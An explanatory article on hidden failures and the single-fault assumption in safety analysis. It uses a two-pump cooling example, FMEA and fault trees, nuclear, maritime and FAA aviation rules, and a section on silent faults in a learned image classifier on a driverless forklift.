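# Hidden failures and the single-fault assumption in the safety analysis of systems with learned components

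## What are a hidden failure and the single-fault assumption?

The single-fault assumption is a rule of safety analysis under which engineers studying the failure of one part of a machine treat it as the only failure in the machine. They apply the rule to equipment as different as weapon systems and drilling ships, and it works well as long as someone finds and repairs each failure before the next one occurs. A hidden failure breaks that condition because neither the operators nor any automatic check detects it when it happens, so nobody knows to repair it.

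A plant might have two pumps that can supply cooling water to a reaction vessel. The main pump runs continuously, and a controller starts the standby pump if the flow drops. If a bearing in the main pump breaks up, the flow falls, an alarm sounds, the standby pump takes over, and a fitter repairs the bearing. If the standby pump's shaft rusts solid instead, water still flows and the control panel shows no change, so the operators don't discover the fault until the main pump stops.

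The rust is a fault, meaning a defect or abnormal state in an item. A failure occurs when the item no longer does what its users require, which for the standby pump is to start on command. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), use the terms slightly differently. They treat a failure as an event at one moment and a fault as the state that lasts afterwards, but they also allow for faults that no breakdown preceded. If the installers had fitted the standby pump with an impeller too small for the job, the pump would have been unfit for its duty since installation. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a systematic fault.

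The main pump's breakdown is an evident failure, one that a person or device detects in time to respond. The standby pump's failure is hidden, which engineers also call latent, dormant or undetectable. A second pump is meant to provide redundancy, and the usual definition of redundancy already contains the single-fault assumption. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has guidelines for ships that hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters. Its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) define redundancy as the ability to maintain or restore a function "when a single failure has occurred". By that definition, the plant with the rusted shaft has no redundancy, even though it has two pumps.

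### The pumps in a worksheet

Analysts trace failures systematically with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each way each item can fail and traces the effect up to the whole system. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, states the single-fault assumption explicitly: each failure, while the analyst studies its effects, "is to be considered the only failure in the system". In the document's checklist of typical failure modes, the main pump's breakdown comes under loss of output during operation, and the standby pump's under failure to operate at a prescribed time.

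Here is one row for each pump, with invented details.

| Item and mode | Function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Detection of failure | Local effect | Effect on cooling | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump, running | Deliver cooling water continuously | Stops while running | Bearing breaks up | Low-flow alarm | Standby pump starts | Brief dip in flow | Minor |
| Standby pump, idle | Start on low flow and take over | Fails to start | Shaft rusted solid | None until a test or a demand | No spare pump | None while the main pump runs | Minor |

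The standby pump's failure looks like the milder of the two when judged by its effect on cooling, because it doesn't cause even a dip. Only the detection column shows the difference. "None" is a legitimate entry in that column, and the Department of Defense lists it alongside warning lights, audible alarms and automatic sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand put detection in the sixth of their twelve columns, and their example of a hidden failure there is also a standby pump that fails to start.

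The severity grade in the last column may be misleading. On the military scale, a minor failure is one that causes no injury or damage but does lead to unscheduled repair. The rusted shaft doesn't meet that definition, because no one orders a repair. The grade also depends on which other parts the analyst assumes are working. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses a similar four-step scale and grades the loss of one of two redundant pumps as marginal. If the analyst assumes that one pump has already failed, the loss of the other becomes critical. An analyst who considers only one failure at a time never assigns the critical grade to that loss. Authorities on the method therefore ask for more than a single-failure analysis when a failure is hidden. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003), an article for maintenance engineers, calls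 such an analysis unacceptable in that case.

Some worksheets also include a detection score from 1 to 10, which is easy to misread. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain, the score ranks the chance of catching a defect before the product reaches the customer. A good score is little evidence that an operator would notice the failure in service.

### The same pumps in a fault tree

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, starting with the accident, which NASA calls the top event, and working back in small steps to the failures that can cause it. For the cooling system, the top event is "no cooling water reaches the vessel". An AND gate directly beneath it shows that the event requires all of the gate's inputs, which here are "the main pump stops" and "the standby pump fails to start". The analyst can add detail by putting an OR gate, which requires only one of its inputs, under either failure.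 For example, the standby pump fails to start if the shaft has rusted solid or if the start signal never arrives.

The analyst uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. If each pump's failure is treated as a single event, this tree has one minimal cut set, in which the main pump stops and the standby pump fails to start. A cut set with only one member would mean that a single failure could cut off the cooling. The tree has no such set, so the design passes the single-fault rule.

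It passes partly because the tree leaves out anything the pumps share. Rausand (2005) draws a more realistic tree for a fire-water system with two pumps, one engine and one valve. Water fails to arrive if the valve fails or if neither pump delivers, and a pump delivers nothing if either it or the engine breaks down. The three minimal cut sets are the two pumps together, the valve alone, and the engine alone. The engine is a cut set by itself even though it appears in the tree only underneath the pumps, where a quick look at the drawing suggests that two things must go wrong.

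The engine is a simple case of a common-cause failure, in which several items fail from one shared cause. NTNU's *Failures and failure analysis*, a summary of a textbook chapter by Rausand, adds the condition that the failures must not be consequences of each other. Two pumps that fail because of the same batch of bad grease would count, but a pump that overloads and wrecks its neighbour would not. A shared cause can make joint failure much more likely. NASA gives the example of a container with three seals in a row, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the seals fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that the seals share, the chance is about one in ten thousand.

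Neither the FMEA nor the fault tree fully describes the rusted shaft. The FMEA row has an entry for detection but none for the combination with a second failure. The fault tree includes the combination, but its AND gate is the same whether the standby pump failed a minute ago or last spring. NASA describes a fault tree as a snapshot of the system at a given time. The analyst accounts for how long a failure has gone unnoticed only later, when assigning it a probability.

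### Hidden from whom?

Definitions of a hidden failure all mention an observer, though not always the same one. The Department of Defense (paragraph 3.1.21) defines an undetectable failure as a postulated failure mode with "no failure detection method by which the operator is made aware of the failure". IMO (paragraph 1.2.15) describes a hidden failure as one "not immediately evident to operations or maintenance personnel" that could stop equipment from performing a function on demand. IMO's definition is wider in that it includes failures people will discover eventually, but narrower in that it covers equipment that operates on demand, such as backup power supplies and protective devices.

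For electronic safety systems, NTNU counts a fault as detected if automatic diagnostic testing finds it, and as undetected otherwise. Dangerous undetected faults, "sometimes called dormant or hidden", are revealed only by a proof test (a deliberate trial of the function) or when the function is actually needed.

Suppose the plant now starts a monthly trial run of the standby pump. On a literal reading of all these definitions, the rusted shaft is still a hidden failure. The trial gives the failure what the Department of Defense calls a detection mechanism, a term that includes diagnostic work by the maintenance crew, but the operator still has no way to notice the failure between trials. A monthly test limits how long the failure can stay hidden. To make the failure evident, the plant would need something like a device that automatically turns the shaft at short intervals and sounds an alarm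 if it sticks.

A design change can also make an evident failure hidden. Suppose the managers decide to run both pumps at once, each able to carry the full flow, with a single flow meter on the shared pipe. If a bearing in the main pump breaks up, the other pump picks up the load and the meter reading hardly changes. The same broken bearing raised an alarm in the first design, but it is now a hidden failure by the test proposed in Efficient Plant, because the overall operation of the system is unaffected. Whether a failure is hidden depends on the people and instruments around it, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the bearing alone.

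In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) of United Airlines classified an airliner's functions by whether the flight crew would notice their loss in the course of normal duties. A function is evident if the crew would notice and hidden if they would not. There are two kinds of hidden function. The first kind, such as an engine's fire detector, works throughout the flight but gives no sign if it stops working. The second kind, such as a fire extinguisher or the standby pump, does nothing until it is needed, so the crew cannot know beforehand whether it will work.

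Nowlan and Heap held that to detect a failure, an observer must be in the right position and have a standard for recognising the condition as a failure. An engine with loose turbine blades runs normally, so the pilots have no reason to suspect anything, but a mechanic who turns the turbine slowly and feels the blades with a length of stiff tubing will find them. Pilots can see a strange reading on a faulty cockpit gauge, but they may report an engine failure when the engine is fine. In records for a fleet of Boeing 747s over ten months of 1975, flight crews made 66.1 percent of the failure reports that originated away from the maintenance base. The rest included defects that mechanics caught early and failures that crews would not normally notice. Nowlan and Heap thought that designers could usually make a hidden function evident by adding instruments. That is sound advice for a pump shaft,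 because everyone agrees what "stuck" means and a sensor can measure it.

### A component that learns from data

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. For an image classifier, developers collect correctly labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a large mathematical function until its outputs match most of the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. On a driverless forklift, such a classifier might label each camera image "person ahead" or "clear". It labels every image, including those unlike any in the training data. Engineers may add a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags inputs or outputs it rates as unsafe during operation. A simple monitor might stop the forklift when the image is too dark, or when a laser scanner detects an obstacle and the classifier's output is "clear".

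Suppose a worker crouches behind a pallet, in a posture rare in the training photographs, and the classifier outputs "clear". A flow meter can detect that a seized pump is delivering no water, but the classifier's wrong label arrives in the usual format at the usual speed. This is a silent fault, meaning that the output is wrong but looks normal and raises no alarm. As with the undersized impeller, the weakness may have been present since the day the truck went into service, without anything having broken.

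The classifier is also in use when it fails, which makes it more like the fire detector than the standby pump. Nowlan and Heap held that a hidden failure could have no direct effect on safety, because such an effect would reveal the failure. A forklift striking a worker does reveal the failure, but too late for anyone to respond. Sorting failures by their visible effects is reasonable when the first effect is a drop in flow, but it works poorly for the classifier because the first effect may be the accident.

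The older methods help only partly. NASA's handbook includes software errors as events in a fault tree, alongside hardware failures and human mistakes. The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure excludes software, and its single-fault assumption concerns hardware whose failures an operator, an instrument or a mechanic can usually find. Because the assumption relies on failures being noticed, it is unclear how it applies to a component that can be wrong and look normal.

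## Why does failure analysis take one failure at a time?

Engineers have kept to the single-fault assumption because it saves a lot of work, two rare failures seldom coincide, and the assumption gives designers a yes-or-no test. Each of these reasons holds only under certain conditions.

### The number of combinations

Suppose a system has 100 items, each of which can fail in four ways. An analyst who takes failures singly has 400 cases to work through. To count the pairs, Ergün, Müller Hainbach and Butzmann (2024), in *Methodology of a hierarchical and automated failure analysis and its advantages*, use the binomial coefficient, which gives the number of ways to choose k objects from n when their order doesn't matter:

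C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

For k = 2 this comes to n(n − 1)/2, so 100 items make 4,950 pairs of items. If each item has F failure modes, every pair of items can fail in F × F ways, and the number of double failures is

C(n, 2) × F² = ½ × 100 × 99 × 4² = 79,200

The formula does not count pairs of failures in the same item. For triples, the analyst multiplies the number of ways to choose three items by F³. The last column below is based on ten minutes per case.

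| Failures at once | Calculation | Cases | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 × 4 | 400 | 67 hours |
| Two | 4,950 × 16 | 79,200 | 13,200 hours |
| Three | 161,700 × 64 | 10,348,800 | 1,724,800 hours |

One person could finish the single failures in two weeks, but the pairs would take nearly eight years and the triples about a thousand. Real products are often larger. For an electronic control unit with 1,000 components and four failure modes each, Ergün and colleagues count 7,996,000 single and double failures.

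*Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures* (Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2009) reports that in practice even a partial analysis of combinations of failures seems too laborious and costly to attempt. It adds that as systems grow, a hand-made table of single failures becomes more likely to contain mistakes and gaps.

Analysing the omitted cases would take a lot of work, but that does not affect whether they are dangerous. The work is also a weaker reason to omit them than it was when analysts did everything by hand, since a computer can work through 79,200 cases if it has a model to run them on.

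### How seldom two failures coincide

Leaving out the pairs would matter little if they almost never happened. Suppose each of the 400 failures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any week, the failures are independent, and the crew finds and repairs each one by the end of the week. The system then has a failure about every 25 weeks. Two failures in different items fall in the same week about once in 24 years, and many of those pairs will do no more harm than the two failures would separately.

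That result depends on the weekly repair, because if a failure goes unrepaired for a year, a second one has far more time to occur. It also depends on every failure being equally likely. In a real system, a pair of common failures can be more likely than one very rare failure, and an analyst who considers only the number of failures will study the rare one and skip the pair.

US reactor licensing has a related problem. In *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that its single-failure rules sometimes focus attention on very rare events, which may carry little risk.

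### A test that a design can pass or fail

If an analyst disables one item in an otherwise healthy system, any change in the system's behavior is the effect of losing that item. Designers can turn this method into a requirement that no single failure may cause an accident. They can check a drawing against this requirement without knowing failure rates, which a probability calculation needs and which may not be available for a new machine.

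Nuclear regulators use a rule called the single-failure criterion. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a review for Canada's nuclear regulator, define it as requiring a system to be able to perform its task in the presence of any single failure. The US design criteria for reactors, *10 CFR 50 App A*, require a plant's own electricity supply, including its batteries, to perform its safety functions "assuming a single failure". According to the Advisory Committee, the criterion is meant to make safety systems highly reliable through redundancy. The committee also credits the search for the worst single failure with systematically exposing design weaknesses and producing generally robust plants.

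The criterion was in use in the United States by 1972, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a trial guide to applying it. Regulators endorsed the guide, with conditions, in June 1973. The IEEE issued four more editions, adding advice on digital computers and on using probabilities to exclude some failures from the analysis. For three decades, regulators endorsed only the 1972 edition, while plant owners worked from various editions. In *Draft Final Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 1.53* (2003), the committee recommended updating the endorsement.

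The word "single" is slightly misleading, because reactor analysts first suppose an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and then add a failure in the equipment that should deal with it. Basic and Vrbanic quote the Western European regulators' version, in which the worst possible failure happens at the most unfavourable time. For some functions, including emergency power, the analyst must also assume that the plant has lost its connection to the grid. Any further failures that the added failure causes count as part of it, and the analysis also includes failures that analysts can identify but nobody can detect.

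The test is also less clear-cut in borderline cases than the definition suggests. International rules let designers leave out the failure of a passive component if they can justify treating that failure as very unlikely. In 2019, NRC staff reviewing a small reactor from NuScale asked the commissioners how to apply the criterion to valves in the emergency cooling system, because they needed direction before they could continue with that part of the design (Doane 2019, *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves*).

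A more basic weakness is that the criterion gives every component the same weight. NRC staff used plant risk models to see how much the redundancy of different systems affected the estimated frequency of core damage. The effect varied by two orders of magnitude. Removing redundancy sometimes raised the frequency a great deal and sometimes hardly changed it. The staff considered three replacements:

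- using the estimated frequency of accident sequences to decide which failures to assume;
- relaxing the redundancy requirements for components of low safety significance;
- setting a reliability target for each safety function, with credit for using different kinds of equipment as well as spares.

The Advisory Committee agreed with the staff in 2005 that it was too early to choose.

Two decades later the NRC in effect made the criterion optional. Applicants for a reactor licence can now use the NRC's *Part 53*, an alternative set of rules that became final in March 2026 and doesn't include the criterion. The NRC left it out on the grounds that it covers a component's loss of function regardless of how much the component matters to risk. Applicants under the new rules evaluate the risk of the whole plant, and the NRC also relies on layered defences and on monitoring performance in service.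 A separate NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the older design criteria without seeking an exemption. Both changes address the uneven value of redundancy, but analysts now need a credible estimate of risk where a drawing used to be enough.

Ships that hold position by computer-controlled thrusters face the same test in graded form. IMO issued its first guidelines for them in 1994 and sorts the ships into three equipment classes:

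- A class 1 ship may lose position after a single fault.
- A class 2 ship must hold position after a single fault in any active component, such as a generator, a thruster or a switchboard. Designers may leave out pipes and cables with adequate protection if their failure would not immediately affect position.
- A class 3 ship must also survive the failure of any pipe or cable, and a fire or flood that disables everything in one compartment.

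In classes 2 and 3, one inadvertent act by an operator counts as a single fault if it is reasonably probable. In class 3, so does the flooding of one compartment, even if it disables dozens of components. The shipping company and its customer normally agree on the class after analysing the consequences of losing position.

### Three premises

The case for analyzing failures one at a time rests on three premises: someone or something notices the first failure, someone acts on it in time, and the failures are independent.

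Analysing one failure at a time saves labour whether or not these premises hold, but it is safe only if they do. The rarity argument depends on all three. If one is false, the problem with the design test is less obvious, because the test still gives a correct answer about a system in which everything works at the start, but the crew may be operating one in which a part has already failed.

IMO has provisions for each premise. On class 2 and 3 ships, designers should fit monitoring to any device whose hidden failure would remove redundancy. The remaining equipment must take over without help from the operators and run long enough for them to end the work safely. Acting in time can therefore mean stopping the job and leaving the repair for later. To keep redundant systems independent, designers should minimize the connections between them and, on class 3 ships, separate them with fire-resistant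 barriers.

These ships also run software that continuously checks whether the vessel would stay in position if the worst single failure happened next. If a generator breaks down, the software can repeat the check without that generator. But it can account only for losses that show up in its data, so a backup that has failed without a signal still counts as available.

According to the international guidance that Basic and Vrbanic summarise, a reactor crew may take a safety component out of service for only a short period if one further failure would then defeat the safety function. If the crew can't restore or replace the component within the specified time, they must shut the plant down or put it in some other safe state. Some countries require enough equipment to cover a repair and a failure at once. A plant might have three pumps that can each deliver the full flow, or four that can each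 deliver half of it, so that the remaining pumps are enough when one is under repair and another breaks.

Spares of this kind don't guarantee independence, since a fire, a flood or a human error can disable several at once.

### Accidents with more than one cause

Critics of single-failure analysis object that it leaves out the combinations of failures that cause accidents. If a design passes the test and the analysis was correct, no single failure can cause the accident being analyzed, so if it happens, a combination must have caused it. As designers get better at removing single causes, combinations account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

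Nuclear experience supports the objection. The Advisory Committee concluded from operating records and risk studies that the criterion had not always ensured adequate reliability. It listed common-cause failures, several independent failures together, failed support systems, damage to equipment in the same place, and multiple human errors. The NRC had already added requirements for particular combinations of failures, including a total loss of alternating-current power and a reactor that fails to shut down on demand. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it also required more dependable backup feedwater systems. Basic and Vrbanic describe European regulators' guidance for new reactors, which goes further. Designers must consider a set of multiple-failure events. One example is the loss of all the main emergency generators from a shared cause, for which designers must provide a different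 kind of equipment.

Adding combinations of failures to the rules one by one covers only those that somebody has already thought of or experienced. Fault trees allow a broader search. The analyst works back from the accident, so they never have to consider pairs that cannot cause it. But each accident needs a separate tree, and any connection missing from the tree may hide a combination.

### Software for pairs and sequences

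Walker and colleagues use automatically generated fault trees to produce an FMEA that includes combinations of failures. Their program, HiP-HOPS, starts from a model of the components and the connections between them. For each component, engineers write logical expressions that relate failures at its output to failures inside it or at its input. For a pump, they might write that outflow stops if the power fails, the mechanism breaks, the pump is blocked or the inflow stops. The program links these expressions along the connections and works back from each system failure to find the minimal cut sets. It then turns them into a table with an extra column for the further failure needed to cause harm.

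In their worked example, four component failures, A to D, can cause two system failures. A causes both by itself. B alone causes the second, and B with C causes the first. C and D do nothing separately but together cause the second. An ordinary FMEA would show no system effect for C or D, as with the rusted standby pump.

The order of failures can matter as well. Walker and colleagues consider a main component, a standby and a switch that activates the standby. If the switch fails first, the standby can't take over when the main component fails. If the switch fails after the standby has started, its failure has no effect. To express this difference, they add operators to the fault tree for "before", "at the same time" and "first, whether or not the other follows". For the two pumps and the controller that starts the standby, their table would look like this.

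| Failure | Further failure | Order | Effect on cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump breaks down | Standby pump breaks down | Any | No water |
| Main pump breaks down | Controller fails | Controller first, or both at once | No water |
| Controller fails | Main pump breaks down | Controller first, or both at once | No water |
| Standby pump breaks down | Main pump breaks down | Any | No water |

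They also tried the method on a simplified car with electronically controlled brakes. If the front left wheel locks and then the rear left, the car may swerve into oncoming traffic. If both lock at the same moment, the driver has even less chance of keeping control, while the reverse order is much less serious. The program found six sequences of faults that lock the front wheel first and five that lock both wheels at once, one of which is a single fault in the shared data line. A table of single failures would have included the data line fault but not the other sequences.

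The engineers, not the program, judged how dangerous each order of locking was, using their knowledge of how cars handle. Walker and colleagues say an analysis typically takes seconds for a system with hundreds of components, but only after engineers have built the model and written the expressions. Engineers can reduce that work by reusing expressions for similar parts.

Ergün and colleagues work forwards from the faults. Their software inserts one or two faults into a simulated circuit, runs the simulation, and records the output. They noticed that many faults have the same effect. In a circuit with two resistors and an amplifier, about 80 single and double faults produced only seven kinds of output. They therefore simulate each part of a product separately, group the faults that behave alike, and combine only the groups when they simulate the whole product.

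They applied the method to three commercial control units, with the results below in round figures.

| Control unit | Components | Runs without grouping | Runs with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burner | 114 | 104,000 | 9,400 |
| Home storage | 133 | 141,000 | 12,200 |
| Heat pump | 172 | 236,000 | 19,000 |

The shorter analysis needs about 91 percent fewer runs on average, which makes a full search of pairs much more practical for circuits of this size. The published comparison covers the number of runs but doesn't show whether the shorter analysis found every dangerous pair that the longer one would have. It could miss some because the grouping is only partly automatic and relies on similar output curves. Two faults that look alike when one circuit runs alone might behave differently once another circuit is faulty too.

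The method also needs a simulation of the product and a list of failure modes for every type of component. For electronic parts, the list is fairly easy to write. A resistor, for example, can break the circuit, short it, or drift to half or double its proper value. Walker and colleagues need a similar list for each component in their model. In both methods, the software combines only the failures engineers have listed, so a failure they leave out will be missing from every pair.

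## Why must a hidden failure be paired with a second one?

An analyst who can't study every pair of failures should start with the pairs in which one failure is hidden. The worksheet for the two cooling pumps lists each pump's failure as minor, which is correct only while the other pump works.

Suppose the standby pump's shaft rusts solid in March. Water keeps flowing, so the analyst marks the rust as harmless and nobody orders a repair. In October, with the shaft still stuck, the main pump's bearing breaks up. The analyst had predicted a brief dip in flow for that breakdown, assuming the standby pump would work. With both pumps out, the vessel loses its cooling.

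The rust is dangerous because it has so little effect at first. If it had slowed the flow in March, someone would have fixed it then.

Paired analysis lets the analyst find the October accident before the plant is built. The analyst assumes the hidden failure is already present and asks what each further single fault would do. The hidden failure comes first because the opposite order is much less likely. If the main pump broke down first, an alarm would sound, and the accident would happen only if the standby pump failed in the few days before the fitter finished the repair.

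Pairing only the hidden failures with other failures also takes far less work than pairing every failure. In the earlier example of 100 items, if 20 of the 400 failures are hidden, all in different items, then 7,730 of the 79,200 pairs include at least one hidden failure. At ten minutes each, one person could review them in about nine months instead of nearly eight years. The analyst can drop many of these pairs quickly. For example, a stuck standby pump matters only alongside faults that stop the main flow.

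Authorities in four fields have written this argument into their rules, in four different ways.

### The US military procedure

The Department of Defense states the single-fault assumption in Task 101, paragraph 4, of its procedure, and in the next sentence makes an exception for non-detectable failures. For these, the analyst must also consider a second failure and determine whether the two together could have a catastrophic or critical result. On the military scale, a catastrophic failure may kill someone or destroy the weapon system, and a critical one may cause severe injury or major damage.

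For safety devices and backups, the paragraph also requires the analyst to assume the condition that creates the need for them. For example, a standby pump is needed when the main pump stops, so the analyst assumes the main pump has already stopped when studying the standby pump's failure to start.

| Failure under study | Already assumed | Effect on cooling | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pump fails to start | Nothing | None | Minor |
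| Standby pump fails to start | Main pump has stopped | No water | Critical |
| Main pump stops | Nothing | Brief dip in flow | Minor |
| Main pump stops | Standby shaft has rusted solid | No water | Critical |

For the pumps, both instructions lead the analyst to the same accident, but they don't always apply to the same items. The backup instruction covers the standby pump even if an alarm would report a stuck shaft. The instruction on non-detectable failures also covers items that are not backups, such as the flow meter. If the meter sticks at a normal reading while both pumps work, it will still show normal flow when the main pump stops, so no alarm will sound and the controller won't start the standby pump.

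Even a second failure may give the operators no warning. The Department of Defense says that if an undetected failure leaves the system in a safe state, the analyst should explore a second failure to find out whether the operator would then see any sign of trouble. Analysts must also mark on the worksheet any end effect that results from a double failure. The department's example is a safety device whose failure may be catastrophic only if the function it guards also exceeds the device's limit.

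Some of the procedure's other outputs still describe a healthy system. Analysts must list all single failure points, which are items whose failure would bring down the system because no redundancy or alternative procedure makes up for it. The main pump isn't on that list, because the plant has a standby. Once the standby's shaft has rusted, the main pump becomes a single failure point, but the list stays the same.

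The procedure also excludes software. An analyst following it would include the circuit board that starts the standby pump but not a mistake in the board's program. If that mistake keeps the program from sending the start signal after a power cut, it is as hidden as the rust and has the same result. The argument for pairing applies equally to software, because it requires only that a fault have no visible effect and stay in place until something else goes wrong.

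### Reactors and ships

*Single Failure Criterion* (Aggarwal, 2003), a presentation to an NRC review committee, states the reactor criterion more narrowly than the definitions above. The criterion requires safety systems to work despite "any single detectable failure", whether it happens before the accident or at any time during it.

The word "detectable" matters because under IEEE 379, the IEEE's standard for applying the criterion, analysts first assume that all the non-detectable failures they can identify are present at once, and then add the single detectable one. If nobody could detect the rusted shaft, the two-pump plant would fail this test as soon as the main pump stopped. The designers would have to make the rust detectable or add another pump, because in effect analysts can't count a backup whose failure is undetectable.

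How strict this is depends on what counts as detection. If a monthly trial run is enough, the rusted shaft is a detectable failure, and the analyst doesn't have to assume it in every case. Under the military definition, the same shaft is undetectable between trials, so the analyst must pair its failure with another.

According to Aggarwal, analysts may also exclude a particular failure from the single-failure analysis on the basis of a probability assessment, operating experience or engineering judgement, but they may not replace the analysis with a probability assessment. Operating experience is a weak reason to exclude a hidden failure, since a failure that nobody notices may also be missing from the records.

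IMO takes a more direct approach for ships that hold position by thrusters. For class 2 and 3 ships, paragraph 3.1.7 of its guidelines requires monitoring of each device that the FMEA identifies as one whose hidden failure would remove redundancy. Analysts can then go back to studying one failure at a time, because the crew will know when a backup has failed.

The emergency stops for the thrusters are an example. Each has its own circuit, and a broken wire in it could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency. IMO therefore wants the circuits on these ships to have loop monitoring, a continuous check that the circuit is intact. It applies similar reasoning to batteries. The software that checks whether the ship could survive its worst single failure may count their stored energy only when reliable measurements of it are available.

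Where it works, this approach is the most attractive of the rules because it deals with the cause of the problem rather than studying its consequences. But it requires a device that can recognise the failure, and that device can also fail.

### "One latent failure plus one" in aircraft

Aviation authorities have assigned numbers to such pairs of failures. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on latent, or hidden, failures in large passenger aircraft, took effect in September 2024. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause an accident in combination with another failure.

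The clearest case behind the rule is the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, described in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for the rule. The aircraft took off with contamination in the control valve of a thrust reverser, a device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Nobody had detected the contamination. A short circuit then occurred, and the two faults together deployed the reverser in flight. All 223 deaths followed from a pair of faults of which one was already present at take-off. (The final rule misdates the accident to 1994.)

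The other evidence is less direct. In the USAir crash near Pittsburgh in 1994, accident investigators thought that a malfunction in the rudder's actuation system had probably started the loss of control. The FAA adds that the investigations of both crashes identified hazards from possible latent-plus-one combinations, which is a weaker claim than that such a pair brought down the USAir aircraft. It also reviewed reports of latent failures that had not led to accidents:

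- a switch for a fire extinguisher, which would have mattered in an engine fire;
- a brake in the system that increases the wing's lift, which would have mattered if a driveshaft had failed;
- a position sensor in the same kind of system, which would have mattered if the drive had failed.

These cases show that aircraft do fly with such failures. They can't show how often the second failure arrives.

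Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board, supports a different part of the rule. A screw mechanism in the tail wore out because it wasn't lubricated enough. The FAA describes the crash as a case of excessive wear in one critical part rather than a pair of failures. It cites the crash as a reason to make certain inspections mandatory, so that crews find this kind of deterioration in time.

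#### Two limits on the pair

The rule keeps an older requirement that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable. In practice, this means about one in a billion per flight hour. The rule also explicitly prohibits any single failure from causing such a condition. The FAA had accidentally deleted that prohibition from its general systems rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it.

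The one-in-a-billion figure is an average over all flights by all aircraft of a type. The FAA contrasts this average risk with specific risk, the risk on a particular flight given a condition such as a latent failure. A type can have a low average risk even when a few of its aircraft are at high risk, because most of its aircraft have no such condition.

For a catastrophe that needs only two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show three things. The first is that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The others are numerical:

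- once any single latent failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe from all further active failures must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- for each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

In the table below, the two middle rows use combinations that the FAA gives, and the outer rows are invented. All four have an average risk of one in a billion.

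| Chance that the latent failure is present | Chance of the active failure per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Not allowed: too many aircraft are one failure from disaster |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Allowed |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Allowed |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | Not allowed: an affected aircraft is likely to crash soon |

Adding the probabilities matters when several hidden failures threaten the same function. Suppose any of five hidden failures could combine with one short circuit to cause a crash, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being present. Each is within the limit by itself, but their probabilities add up to 1 in 400, which exceeds the limit, so the design fails the requirement.

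The FAA decided that analysts should not try to estimate the probability of a jam in the flight controls. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were extremely improbable, except for those just before landing. They must now assume that a jam occurs and show that the aircraft can still land safely. Any additional failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. A jam is not usually hidden, but the approach is useful wherever analysts know that a fault is possible and have no credible figure for how often it happens.

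The aviation rule applies to any equipment or system on the aircraft, with no blanket exclusion like the military one, but it is still awkward to apply to software. In the proposal, the FAA defined an error as, among other things, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure but doesn't count as one. A program that has been wrong since delivery contains such an error, and it is hard to say what probability an analyst should give to the error itself.

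#### The comments

The proposal went further than the final rule by applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the manufacturer could show that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply however many other failures were needed to cause harm, so a latent failure that needed four others would face the same limit as one that needed only one. The FAA agreed. It moved the figure to its guidance as one way to comply and noted that its expert working group had recommended the limit only for latent-plus-one combinations.

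For the wider group, the rule still imposes a duty but sets no numerical limit. Manufacturers must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical or, if they can't, minimise the time it stays latent. Garmin also won an exception for systems that still meet the average-risk limits when the analyst assumes that the latent failure has already occurred. That seems reasonable, because such a system has enough protection left without the failed part. The equivalent European rule has no such exception.

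Boeing proposed a simpler version of the 1 in 1,000 limit that would apply to "the latent failure", in the singular. Under that wording, the five hidden faults in the example above could each have passed separately. The FAA instead adopted the European approach of adding the probabilities together.

The FAA first proposed to define a latent failure as one that is not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance personnel. After Brazil's aviation authority pointed out that maintenance crews do find latent failures in their periodic checks, the FAA changed the definition to a failure that is not detected or announced when it occurs. Boeing, Garmin, the Canadian authority and industry associations wanted to limit the term to failures that last more than one flight. The FAA refused because a failure is latent however briefly it stays undetected. But it lets manufacturers show that they have minimised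 latency by keeping it to no more than one flight.

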